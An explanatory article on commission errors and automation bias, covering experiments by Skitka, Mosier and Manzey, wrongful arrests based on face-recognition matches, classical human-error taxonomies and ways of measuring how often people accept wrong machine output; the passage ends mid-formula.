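# Commission Errors from Uncritical Acceptance of AI Output across Levels of Automation

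## What a commission error is

A commission error is a mistake a person makes by acting on a machine's wrong output without checking it, or despite available evidence against it. The term comes from aviation psychology, where Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied in the 1990s how people respond to wrong instructions from a cockpit computer. Researchers have since applied the idea to doctors, recruiters and others who take advice from AI.

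An arrest in Tennessee in July 2025 shows the pattern. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a suspect in several bank frauds. The neighbouring West Fargo department used face recognition software, which identified what its police chief called a "potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps". West Fargo passed this on to Fargo, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed on Bogus AI Evidence* (2026). Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, lived more than 1,000 miles away and says she had never been to North Dakota. She spent over five months in jail, as Sottile reported for CNN. Her lawyer then produced bank records, which are ordinary evidence in a bank fraud case, showing that she was making purchases in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. The case was dismissed on Christmas Eve. Fargo's police chief learned only in March 2026 that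 the lead had come from the neighbouring department's AI and not from a state database, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka gives the definition of a commission error that she and Mosier used. People commit the error when they follow an automated message without "verifying it against other available information", or when they follow it even though other sources contradict it. The error requires that the output is wrong, that the operator (the person who receives the output and can still accept, change or reject it) acts on it, and that evidence against it was available.

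An experiment in the same report had all three. Skitka gave 80 students a simple flight simulation in which they tracked a moving target, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map and responded when gauges went into the red. Half of them had an aid, a program that announced events and gave directives for responding to them. Over 100 events, the aid gave 88 correct directives and six wrong ones, and failed to announce the other six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did, so the evidence against each wrong directive was on the same screen. On average they followed 3.92 of the six anyway. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and one student followed none. They did not think the aid was infallible. On average they guessed that about 82% of its directives were right, when the true figure was 94%.

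### Neighbouring terms

An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the machine did not report it. In Skitka's study, students with an aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to report, compared with 0.18 for students without one. Omission and commission errors were easy to tell apart when aids were alarms that either sounded or didn't, but the distinction is harder to draw when a system always produces an answer. If an AI reports that a scan is normal and the radiologist signs it off, she may have both missed a tumour that the AI did not report and followed a wrong statement. Commission error seems the better label, because she had an output she could have rejected.

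A commission error is an event, while automation bias is a tendency to let the machine's output replace one's own search for information and weighing of it. The literature does not always keep the two separate. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, uses the term "automation bias" for the omission and commission errors themselves. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, quotes a formal definition from Mosier's work that combines the tendency and both errors in one sentence. The distinction matters because someone can have the tendency for years without making an error, as long as the machine is right.

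Complacency means checking a machine's work less than the task requires. It can lead to either error, but accepting a wrong output doesn't prove that someone was complacent. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argued that complacency often seems the natural explanation when the real cause is a more complicated process of deciding under uncertainty. Calling someone complacent also requires a standard for how much checking is enough, since a person who rarely checks a machine that is rarely wrong may be spending their time sensibly.

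The opposite fault, often called disuse, is rejecting correct output. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) saw signs of it in 28 pathology experts, who seemed reluctant to accept an AI's estimate when it contradicted their own, whether or not the AI was right. An operator who rejects everything makes no commission errors but gets no benefit from the aid. An aid can help even when commission errors are common. Skitka's students responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events with the aid and to 83.68 without it.

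### Two hard cases

Skitka's definition excludes errors made when the operator had nothing to check the output against, since both halves of it refer to other available sources. For example, a clerk might act on a wrong AI translation of a letter in a language that nobody in the office reads. Telling the clerk to be more vigilant would not help, but a better translation or a second translator would.

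The definition depends heavily on what "available" means. In Skitka's laboratory, the gauges were a few inches from the false message, whereas the records that cleared Lipps had to be requested from a bank. Her arrest was not a commission error if "available" means "already in front of the operator", but nearly every mistake made with a machine's help is one if it means "in existence somewhere". A workable definition between these extremes is evidence that the operator could have obtained with the time and powers that the job gave them. Under that definition, the arrest was a commission error, and so was the clerk's mistake if there was a translator down the hall.

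A lack of independent evidence (information about the case that doesn't come from the machine) can also be a reason not to act. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a pending Kentucky case in which Alain Vizcay Osorio, arrested for check fraud in 2024, accuses a detective of relying on a face match alone. According to the complaint, the department's policy allowed such a match to be used only as a lead. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit go ahead, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". This rule is stricter than the psychologists' definition because an officer is at fault under it for acting on the AI's output alone, whether or not there was contrary evidence to find.

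An operator who checks an AI's output carefully but still accepts a wrong answer has made an ordinary misjudgement, not a commission error. For example, a pathologist compares an AI's wrong estimate with the slide, sees nothing against it and signs. She neither skipped the check nor overrode contrary evidence. If she had noticed that the slide looked different and deferred to the AI anyway, she would have made a commission error. Counting evidence she overlooked as evidence she overrode seems too broad, because every missed diagnosis in which the AI was also wrong would then be a commission error. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) locate the moral fault in deference that interferes with the operator's duty to exercise judgement, a duty this pathologist fulfilled.

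The two pathologists look the same from the outside, and experiments usually can't tell them apart. Skitka counted any response that matched a wrong directive as a commission error. This mattered little in her experiment because the gauges were always right and easy to read, so checking them would have exposed the error. In medicine, the right answer is often hard to find even for someone who checks.

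Recent papers also narrow the definition in different ways. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* limits the term to clinicians who follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, which excludes those who never looked for such information. Rosbach and colleagues define it as adopting wrong output without critical evaluation, so it is unclear whether the term covers a clinician who checked the output and then deferred to it.

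### Two ways of counting

Take an invented aid that gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 95 of them. The operator could check every case, and she accepts three of the five wrong outputs. Her acceptance rate for wrong output, meaning the share of the wrong outputs that she accepts, is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Commission errors occur in 3 cases out of 100, or 3%. Both figures are correct and they describe the same work. A simple product connects them:

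commission errors per case = share of outputs that are wrong × acceptance rate for wrong output

In this example, the result is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. A second invented example shows why the distinction matters. The aid is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, but its operator is more careful and accepts only six of those 20 wrong outputs.

| | Wrong outputs per 100 cases | Wrong outputs accepted | Acceptance rate for wrong output | Commission errors per 100 cases |
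|---|---|---|---|---|
| First invented aid | 5 | 3 | 60% | 3 |
| Second invented aid | 20 | 6 | 30% | 6 |
| Skitka's students | 6 | 3.92 | 65% | 3.9 |

One operator can be half as likely as another to accept a wrong output and still make twice as many commission errors, if the first sees four times as many wrong outputs. The share of wrong outputs that people accept measures how well they catch a machine's mistakes, but a hospital that wants to know how many patients those mistakes will harm needs the number of commission errors per case.

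A study that reports 60% and one that reports 3% may therefore have found the same behaviour. To convert one figure into the other, a reader has to know how often the aid was wrong. The systematic review of 74 studies in Goddard's 2012 thesis found that studies rarely reported this. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) also found large discrepancies in how studies report automation bias.

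In many experiments, the researchers chose the AI's error rate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. On those 12, even the very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of the mammograms correctly, so they were wrong 54.5% of the time. Those mistakes amount to about 13% of all 50 mammograms. The 13% figure would have been half as large if the researchers had planted six wrong suggestions and the readers had behaved the same way, so it is a poor guide to what would happen with a real product.

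### Correct judgements that wrong advice overturns

The acceptance rate also includes errors that people would have made without advice. An operator may agree with a wrong output because she had already reached the same wrong answer. In Goddard's pooled analysis of four medical studies, participants who received wrong computer advice made the wrong decision 231 times out of 427 (54%). Participants who saw the same kind of case with no advice were wrong 172 times out of 407 (42%). The advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, but on these raw totals, roughly three quarters of the errors made with wrong advice would have happened anyway.

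Goddard and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower measure in their 2012 review. The operator answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. An error counts only if wrong advice changed a correct first answer to a wrong one, which is known in the medical literature as a negative consultation. In the example of the first invented aid, suppose the operator had begun with the right answer in two of the three cases where she accepted a wrong output. She would then have made two errors by this measure and three by the acceptance rate.

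Four studies in Goddard's review reported such reversals in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of them, doctors using a diagnostic program abandoned a correct answer in 21 of 272 cases. These figures are low partly because the denominator is every case, including those in which the advice was right. The 7% that Rosbach and colleagues report is low partly for the same reason. Their experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI, and an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold. In 38 of 560 aided assessments, an expert gave up a correct estimate after wrong advice. This 7% is therefore not comparable with the 54.5% for experienced radiologists, and it does not show that pathologists are eight times harder to mislead. Some of the formulas that Campagner and colleagues (2026) list use a different denominator, the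 cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first.

Some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since an expert who judges the same image twice, two weeks apart, can place it on different sides of a threshold with no AI involved. Because there are only two possible answers, every such change from a correct answer counts as agreement with the AI's wrong answer. A control group that judged the images twice without AI would show how often this happens, but Goddard notes that the studies in the review had no such group.

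The measure also requires an initial answer from the operator, because it counts only correct judgements that the machine's output overturns. It therefore leaves out operators who accept the output from the start without forming their own view, although they are perhaps the clearest examples of uncritical acceptance.

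## Where the error fits in classical taxonomies of human error

The older classifications of human error, which come from nuclear engineering and cognitive psychology, put commission errors in quite different categories. In an invented case, a hospital doctor is treating an infection with an aminoglycoside, an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys. An AI aid suggests the standard dose, but the patient has kidney disease and should get less. The blood test that shows this is one click away in the record. The doctor accepts the suggestion and signs the order. Automation researchers would call this a commission error because she acted on a wrong output that she could have checked.

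### Omission and commission in nuclear plants

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives analysts methods and estimated probabilities for human errors that affect a plant's safety equipment. A chapter of the 1980 draft, the NRC's *Explanation of Some Basic Terms*, lists five kinds of error. A person can leave out a task or step (omission), perform it incorrectly (commission), add an act that should not have happened, do things out of order, or act too early or too late. The last three are also errors of commission, but they are listed separately because their causes often differ.

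The doctor's order is an error of commission under this scheme because she performed the task of prescribing but got the dose wrong. It would still be one if she had misread a printed table or mistyped a number with no AI involved, because the NRC handbook defines an error as any human action outside the limits the system tolerates, regardless of its cause.

The handbook's basic measure is the human error probability, which is the number of times people made a particular error divided by the number of opportunities they had to make it. Both ways of counting commission errors fit this formula. The result is the acceptance rate for wrong output if each wrong output counts as an opportunity, and commission errors per case if every case does.

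### Two meanings of "commission"

Mosier and Skitka kept the words "omission" and "commission" but defined them by how the machine fails. An omission error follows a missing message, and a commission error follows a wrong one. The old and new meanings often agree, so the difference is easy to miss.

| What happens | Reliability analysis | Automation research |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor working without AI types 5 mg instead of 0.5 mg | Commission | Neither |
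| An AI suggests a wrong dose and the doctor prescribes it | Commission | Commission |
| An AI alarm stays silent about a dangerous result and the doctor does not treat it | Omission | Omission |
| An AI reports "normal, no action needed" and the doctor discharges a patient who needs treatment | Omission | Commission |
| A doctor enters a dose ten times too high, the AI dose checker stays silent and she signs | Commission | Omission |

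The discharged patient is the hardest of these cases to classify, because the doctor followed advice but the patient came to harm from not being treated. Alberdi and colleagues use Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance, which means acting because a system gives a warning, and reliance, which means taking no action because the system indicates that all is well. They pair undue compliance with commission errors and undue reliance with omission errors, which would seem to make the discharge an omission error.

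That pairing suits an alarm, which can indicate that all is well only by staying silent. A written report of "normal" is an output that the doctor can reject, so the discharge counts as a commission error, like the radiologist's signed-off scan. But a hospital's incident register would probably list the same event as a failure to treat, and two studies of the same AI could classify it differently, one as commission and the other as omission. Anyone comparing such studies needs to know both whether there was an output to reject and whether the harm came from an action or a failure to act.

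Many commission errors in the newer sense also contain an omission in the older sense. Skitka's definition includes following a message without verifying it, which means skipping a step. The doctor who signs without opening the blood test omits the check and then performs the task incorrectly. If she opens the test, sees the problem and follows the aid anyway, there is no omission.

### Slips and mistakes

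The psychologist Donald Norman found labels of this kind unhelpful because they don't explain how an error comes about. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), he examined roughly 1,000 incidents and defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. He set aside what psychologists call mistakes, which are errors of decision-making and problem-solving in which someone may correctly carry out a flawed intention.

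The doctor's error is normally a mistake rather than a slip, since she meant to order that dose and did. It would be a slip if she had decided on a lower dose but clicked "accept" because she clicks it dozens of times a day. Norman calls this a capture error, in which a familiar sequence takes over from a similar but rarer one. His example is a driver who plans to stop at the fish shop but follows the usual route home without stopping. The slip could also be a mode error, in which the person misjudges what state the system is in. Norman describes a text editor in which typing the word "edit" could destroy a manuscript if the program was expecting commands. Similarly, a doctor might click on a dose to see the reasoning behind it while the software is in a mode where a click signs the order.

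This kind of slip is hardly uncritical acceptance, because the doctor had already rejected the output. But an experiment that counts every response matching a wrong directive would include it.

The distinction also affects who is likely to catch the error. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, classified incidents reported to a US aviation safety database. Relatively few were slips, apparently because pilots notice them and correct them before anything reportable happens. Mistakes and lapses (failures to carry out a required action) were harder for the pilot to detect, and in most cases air traffic control had to step in. The sample leaves out errors that nobody noticed, so it can't show how common each type is. But the reason for the difference should apply to prescribing too. A doctor can notice a slip because the screen shows something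 she did not intend, but after a mistake it shows what she intended, so a pharmacist or a nurse will probably have to correct it.

Alexander uses the older terms in yet another way, equating omissions with lapses and counting both slips and mistakes as errors of commission. This puts an accidental click in the same category as deliberate acceptance of AI output.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge; Signals, Signs, and Symbols, and Other Distinctions* (1983) classifies behaviour by how much conscious thought it takes. Skill-based behaviour is practised and largely automatic, like steering a car. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored response. Knowledge-based behaviour is for situations without a stored response, where a person has to work out what is going on and make a plan.

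People also use information differently at each level. At the rule-based level it serves as a sign, a cue that triggers a known response, and at the knowledge-based level as a symbol, whose meaning the person has to interpret. An AI's suggested dose is a sign if seeing it on the screen prompts the doctor to approve it, and a symbol if she treats it as a claim about the patient and compares it with what she knows about the drug and the patient's kidneys.

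The psychologist James Reason combined Rasmussen's levels with the distinction between slips and mistakes. Slips and lapses belong to the skill-based level, where the plan is sound but its execution fails. Mistakes are either rule-based or knowledge-based. His chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* gives medical examples. A doctor who writes 5 mg instead of 0.5 mg has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A doctor who uses the wrong formula to adjust an aminoglycoside dose for a patient with kidney problems has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't know that the dose needs adjusting has made a knowledge-based mistake.

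### Acceptance as a rule-based mistake

None of these examples involves an AI, but the doctor who accepts the aid's dose seems closest to making a rule-based mistake. She has seen the aid suggest hundreds of doses, nearly all of them right, and now works by a rule such as "the aid is normally right, so follow it". When it suggests a dose in a familiar situation, she signs.

Reason lists three ways people go wrong with rules, and the dosing error could be any of them. The doctor may have misapplied a good rule, if the aid is reliable for most patients but not for those with kidney disease. She may have applied a bad rule, if the aid is often wrong but she seldom hears what happened to her patients. Or she may have failed to apply a good rule, if the hospital taught her to check the kidneys before ordering this drug.

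Skitka's experiment is consistent with the rule-based reading but doesn't prove it. The aid was usually right, so a student who always followed its directives would have done well, and the wrong directives were exceptions to that rule. But the responses Skitka recorded don't show whether a student was applying a rule, had misread a gauge or was pressing keys out of habit.

Following a good rule may not be a mistake at all, even when the outcome is bad. Reason's chapter describes errors as a by-product of mental habits that are useful overall. Suppose an aid is wrong once in 10,000 orders, checking takes ten minutes and the worst outcome is a mild rash. A doctor who doesn't check is probably using her time well, even if a patient occasionally gets a rash. In the aminoglycoside case, the check takes one click and too high a dose can damage the patient's hearing, so not checking is hard to defend.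 Whether acceptance counts as a mistake therefore depends partly on the effort of checking and the possible harm, and not only on what the doctor was thinking.

The rule-based reading fails in several situations, including after long practice and after an interruption. The Josie King Foundation's patient-safety course, *Human Performance*, describes how people's performance moves towards the skill-based level as they gain expertise. After thousands of orders, the doctor may click "accept" as part of the movement of prescribing, without deciding to follow the aid. If she meant to open the blood test but a phone call interrupted her, the error is a lapse. Reason notes that people who return to a task after an interruption often believe they were further along than they were.

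She might also open the test and misread it. Train drivers sometimes see a red signal as green because they have always met a green one at that point, and a doctor who expects a normal result could make the same kind of error. Reason classes this as a slip, which is a failure of execution. Automation research would not count it as a commission error, just as it would not count the case of the pathologist who checked the slide and saw nothing wrong.

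Acceptance is a knowledge-based mistake when the doctor has no suitable rule and has to reason. For example, she might be using an unfamiliar drug and find the AI's explanation convincing because she doesn't know that kidney function matters for it. The boundary with rule-based mistakes is blurred, though, because someone without the medical knowledge would fall back on the rule that "the aid is normally right". Her mistake would then be rule-based in trusting the AI and knowledge-based in misjudging the drug.

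In Reason's taxonomy, some acceptances of AI output are violations, meaning deliberate departures from a safe procedure, rather than errors. For example, a doctor commits a violation if her hospital requires her to check every dose the AI recommends and she knowingly skips the check to save time. This would still be an error under the NRC handbook's definition, which includes deliberate acts by people who believe that their own way is better.

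For an experienced operator in routine work, "rule-based mistake" is probably the best first guess, but that classification needs evidence of what the person was thinking, such as an interview soon afterwards or a record of what they looked at.

### Visible form and cause

Erik Hollnagel based his classification on this difference between what people do and why they do it. Borrowing from genetics, he called the visible form of an error its phenotype and the cause its genotype. Bolton (2017), in *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, sets Hollnagel's phenotypes beside Reason's causes. The nine simplest phenotypes are departures from a planned series of actions, such as omitting an action, repeating it, starting it too early or adding an unplanned one.

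For the aminoglycoside, the plan is to read the suggestion, open the blood test, adjust the dose and sign. An observer would see the doctor leave out two actions and then sign an order for a dose that was not in the plan. These phenotypes would be the same whether she had forgotten the test, trusted the aid or never learned that kidney function affects the dose. Software that records clicks could detect that she did not open the test, but the hospital would need other evidence to find out why.

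Hollnagel's division also applies to the terms used in automation research. "Commission error" mostly names a visible form, since it describes an act, the output it matched and the available evidence. "Automation bias" and "complacency" are proposed causes. Anyone who infers automation bias from the number of commission errors alone infers a cause from a visible form, which Hollnagel's scheme is meant to prevent.

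### Adding the machine

All these taxonomies classify what the doctor did, although the aid went wrong first. Two recent proposals also try to classify the machine's part. Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that researchers had defined automation failure too narrowly or too broadly to explain how people respond to it. Their taxonomy has three categories of problems that automation causes for people and a separate category for human and organisational slips and misconceptions.

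The wrong dose could belong to any of the four categories. It is an elementary failure if an isolated part failed, such as a broken connection that kept the blood test results from reaching the aid. It is a systemic failure if the parts work together badly, for example if the laboratory reports kidney function in one unit and the aid reads it as another. If the screen shows the dose without indicating that the aid ignored kidney function, the interaction between human and machine has failed. Poor training in what the aid can do would go in the separate category.

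Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubts that such cases can be separated neatly. Staff may seem badly trained because a poor interface makes the system hard to learn, so she would give one event several labels. That seems right for the wrong dose, which might occur only if a test result is missing, the screen is uninformative and the doctor is untrained. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, proposes widening the analysis to several people and machines in one system, which would include the pharmacist and the nurse who also let the dose through.

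Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, apply Rasmussen's levels to the machine itself. They distinguish four kinds of failure:

- A basic failure is a fault in equipment such as a sensor, and resembles a human skill-based error.
- A design-induced failure resembles a rule-based error. The machine works as built, but its designers did not foresee the situation.
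- A coordination failure arises between person and machine, for instance when they use different information.
- A systemic failure arises when several automated functions and people interact badly.

Their main example is MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down to prevent a stall. The original version did so for 8.5 seconds at a time whenever the wing's measured angle to the airflow was too high, the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted. On two flights that ended in fatal crashes, a faulty sensor reported a high angle from the start, although the aircraft was climbing normally. A person who could see that signal and understood its purpose would have suspected the sensor, but MCAS lacked that understanding and applied its rule.

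The dosing case has the same structure twice. The aid applies its rule for standard doses to an unusual patient, and the doctor then applies her rule of following the aid to an unusual output. Van Paassen and colleagues also describe how one faulty sensor on the 737 MAX fed several functions. Similarly, a hospital pharmacy's dose checker might rely on the same out-of-date kidney result as the prescribing aid. The two systems would agree, and the doctor might take their agreement as confirmation even though she has no independent evidence.

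For the machine, the scheme covers only skill-based and rule-based failures, because van Paassen and colleagues judged that the AI of the time had no real awareness of context or goals. That limit is out of date because AI agents now interpret situations and draw up plans. A current aid can therefore also have knowledge-based failures, such as reasoning its way to a wrong dose and giving a plausible argument for it. Coordination and systemic failures also have no obvious counterpart among Rasmussen's levels, which describe a single mind.

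### Whether the labels blame the operator

Critics often complain that this vocabulary blames the operator for faults in the design. Alberdi and colleagues object to the term "over-reliance" because it assumes a cause and so leads to the wrong remedy, such as training staff to rely less on the machine. In their study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, some readers made more errors with the software on some cases even though they reported distrusting it. A tool that raises many false alarms can use up a reader's time and attention, so that she misses a cancer without having followed the tool's advice, and training her to trust it less would not solve that problem.

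For a similar reason, makers and regulators of medical devices now say "use error" instead of "user error". The newer term describes an event in the use of a device without implying that the user was at fault. "Commission error" is also fairly neutral, but "uncritical acceptance" is not.

The usual reply is that a classification need not assign blame. The NRC handbook says so and argues that blame creates an emotional atmosphere that makes it harder to find a remedy. James Reason likewise calls it a bad mistake to treat errors in general as a moral issue, and notes that the best people can make the worst errors.

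This answers the complaint about what the words mean, but not Chiou's point that a label can steer an investigation regardless of the intent behind it. "Automation failure" directs attention to how the technology was developed and tested, and "human performance challenges" to the operator's training and responsibility. Neither phrase naturally directs attention to the organisation that bought the system. In the Lipps case, Fargo's police chief did not know for months that the lead had come from another department's AI, which an inquiry into one detective's judgement could easily have missed.

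Checking how many people make the same error, as the NRC handbook suggests, is a better safeguard than careful wording. When only one worker ignores a well-written procedure, the cause is probably the worker, but when most workers ignore it, the procedure is probably hard to use. In Skitka's experiment, all but one of the students with an aid followed at least one wrong directive, so by this test the cause was probably the situation she had put them in.

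## How a wrong output comes to be accepted

An operator can accept a wrong output because she did not check all the evidence against it, saw the evidence but followed the machine anyway, or looked at the evidence without taking it in. To tell these causes apart, researchers need a record of what the operator looked at and a test of what she noticed. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used both in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

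### Three routes to the same error

In the second of two experiments, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an aid named the fault and proposed a repair, which it carried out if the student confirmed. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and other readings. Each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it, so the software could log which ones they opened. The researchers had trained the students to diagnose the faults by hand, told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check it.

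At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and the student answered questions about which readings they had opened and what those had shown. Eleven of the 88 accepted the diagnosis:

- Six had not opened all the readings they needed to expose the error.
- Four had opened all of them but could not correctly recall what they had seen.
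- One had opened everything and recalled it correctly, but followed the aid anyway and could not give a clear reason.

Three of the four students with faulty recall said that nitrogen was flowing at its standard rate, as it would have been if the aid had been right. The actual flow was much lower. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had gaps in their recall. The comparison may overstate the difference, because a reading is easier to remember once someone has noticed that it contradicts the aid. But in the team's first experiment, students who missed a wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual on each reading, while those who caught it slowed down.

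These four students opened the readings in the simulation without taking them in, which seems closer to skipping the check than to misjudging the result. The readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis and the students knew how to interpret them, so an attentive look would have exposed the error. Their mistake therefore seems different from that of the pathologist, who checked the slide and saw nothing wrong.

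Eleven people are too few to show how common each route is. In earlier experiments with the same kind of simulation, most students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had skipped part of the check, whereas in the first experiment of the 2012 paper, 11 of the 18 who accepted one had opened everything they needed to check it. Knowingly overriding the evidence may have been rare only because the evidence was so clear. A doctor looking at an ambiguous scan can more easily explain away findings that conflict with the AI.

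### How the aid's record affects trust and checking

The same experiment tested how an aid's successes and failures affect its users. Half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Students in both halves then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one.

| Students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
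|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference.

Manzey and colleagues also tracked trust in the two groups with the longer session, using students' ratings on a ten-point scale. Among students who saw no early failure, trust rose while the aid kept working, then dropped sharply after the final wrong diagnosis to slightly below where it had started. Among those who saw an early failure, trust fell at once and recovered slowly. The researchers estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one.

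Students who had seen an early failure checked more, opening 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. The difference lasted for the whole session, even as the first group's trust returned, so asking people how much they trust a tool is a poor way to find out whether they check it.

Manzey and colleagues explain these results with two feedback loops. Each success raises trust and makes checking seem less necessary, and if checking less has no bad consequences, the habit grows stronger. A failure has the opposite and much stronger effect. The trust ratings fit both loops, but the students' behaviour supports only the one driven by failure. They did not check significantly less as successes accumulated, and a longer run of successes did not make them more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. Two hours may be too short for a habit that develops over months at work.

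### Trust in Skitka's flight simulation

The students in Skitka's study followed most of the wrong directives even though they knew that the aid could fail and the gauges could not. Afterwards, she asked them what they thought of the aid and compared their answers with their errors.

In Skitka's table, students who thought the aid erred more often followed fewer of its wrong directives (a correlation of −0.44 between the share of directives they thought were inappropriate and the number of wrong directives they followed). But in the text, she writes that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, which would be surprising. The table is probably right. Students were asked how often the aid had failed, which matches the table's labels, and those who believed that the aid made them more accurate followed more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.59). In the text, Skitka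 seems to have treated students' estimates of the aid's failures as estimates of its reliability.

The correlation doesn't show that distrust protected anyone, because a student who kept looking at the gauges would have caught more wrong directives and might therefore have concluded that the aid was often wrong.

The strongest correlation, 0.66, was with the feeling that the aid let students off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) connects the research to social loafing, people's tendency to work less hard when they share a task with others, and a computer may count as a teammate. The article also suggests that people defer to computers as authorities. If so, we would expect them to follow a computer even when they can see evidence against it, and Skitka tested this directly.

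### When the contrary evidence is in plain view

In three further studies, Skitka gave students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each source was. In one scenario, the student is flying a plane, hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which differed in the reliability of the two sources and the distance to the nearest airport.

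Skitka scored the choices from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). The average was 0.01 for the 70 students in the plane scenario, −0.01 in a second scenario about a car that might be overheating, and 0.04 in a third about a nuclear reactor. If people tend to discount evidence that contradicts a computer, the averages should have been well above zero. In the plane scenario, most students followed the more reliable source, whichever it was.

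Skitka concluded that people in her flight simulation had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than seeing the evidence and discounting it. That is a reasonable inference, but the scenarios differ from real work in ways that make good decisions easier. The students had no other task, and they knew exactly how reliable each source was, which doctors and police officers rarely do. The averages also hide differences between people. In the plane scenario, scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer. The scenarios also could not detect people who look at evidence without taking it in, because Skitka made sure everyone understood both messages before choosing.

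Students showed a different bias in the car and reactor scenarios, where one source called for action and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. They tended to side with whichever source called for action. In the reactor scenario, they averaged +0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. This bias was stronger when failing to shut down could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students preferred to stop in a safe neighbourhood but had no clear preference in a dangerous one.

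This makes the flight simulation results harder to interpret. The wrong directives in the simulation were all instructions to act, while the gauges usually indicated a different action or none. Some of the errors may therefore reflect a preference for acting over waiting, whatever the source of the advice. By the same logic, an AI's wrong recommendation to operate may be harder to resist than a wrong recommendation to leave the patient alone.

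### The false fire warning

Professional pilots made the same kind of error in a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and Heers published in 1998. The pilots flew highly computerised airliners, and during the simulation the aircraft's alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. According to Aviation Today, virtually all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

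The pilots' accounts of their decisions were also unreliable. Mosier and colleagues found that the pilots were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. The students who recalled a normal nitrogen flow made a similar mistake. An investigator who relies on interviews could therefore attribute the error to the wrong route, because a pilot who remembers a confirming cue will sound like someone who checked. A log of what the person opened, or a recording of their eye movements, is safer evidence.

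The researchers also varied how accountable pilots were for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation, however, were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. This fits Skitka's finding about off-loaded responsibility. But the researchers found the pattern only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may both feel accountable and check more.

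### Attention or a sensible economy

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed much of this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They argue that complacency and most automation bias come from how people distribute their attention. An operator with several tasks has limited attention, so when an aid works well, she shifts her attention to tasks that seem to need it more. Because the aid is usually right, nothing happens to correct her. When the aid then makes a mistake, she either doesn't look at the contrary evidence or looks at it without processing it. How strong this effect is depends on the person, the situation and the aid.

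Skitka's flight simulation fits this account well, because students had to keep a marker on a moving target throughout, and a gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds before resetting. The account also explains how someone can open every necessary reading and still miss the problem. It does less to explain the one student who knew what the readings showed and followed the aid anyway, which is perhaps why Parasuraman and Manzey claim to explain only most cases of automation bias.

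A rival view is that skipping checks is often rational when an aid is nearly always right. On this view, a check is worth making only when

chance that the output is wrong × chance that a check would reveal it × harm prevented > cost of the check

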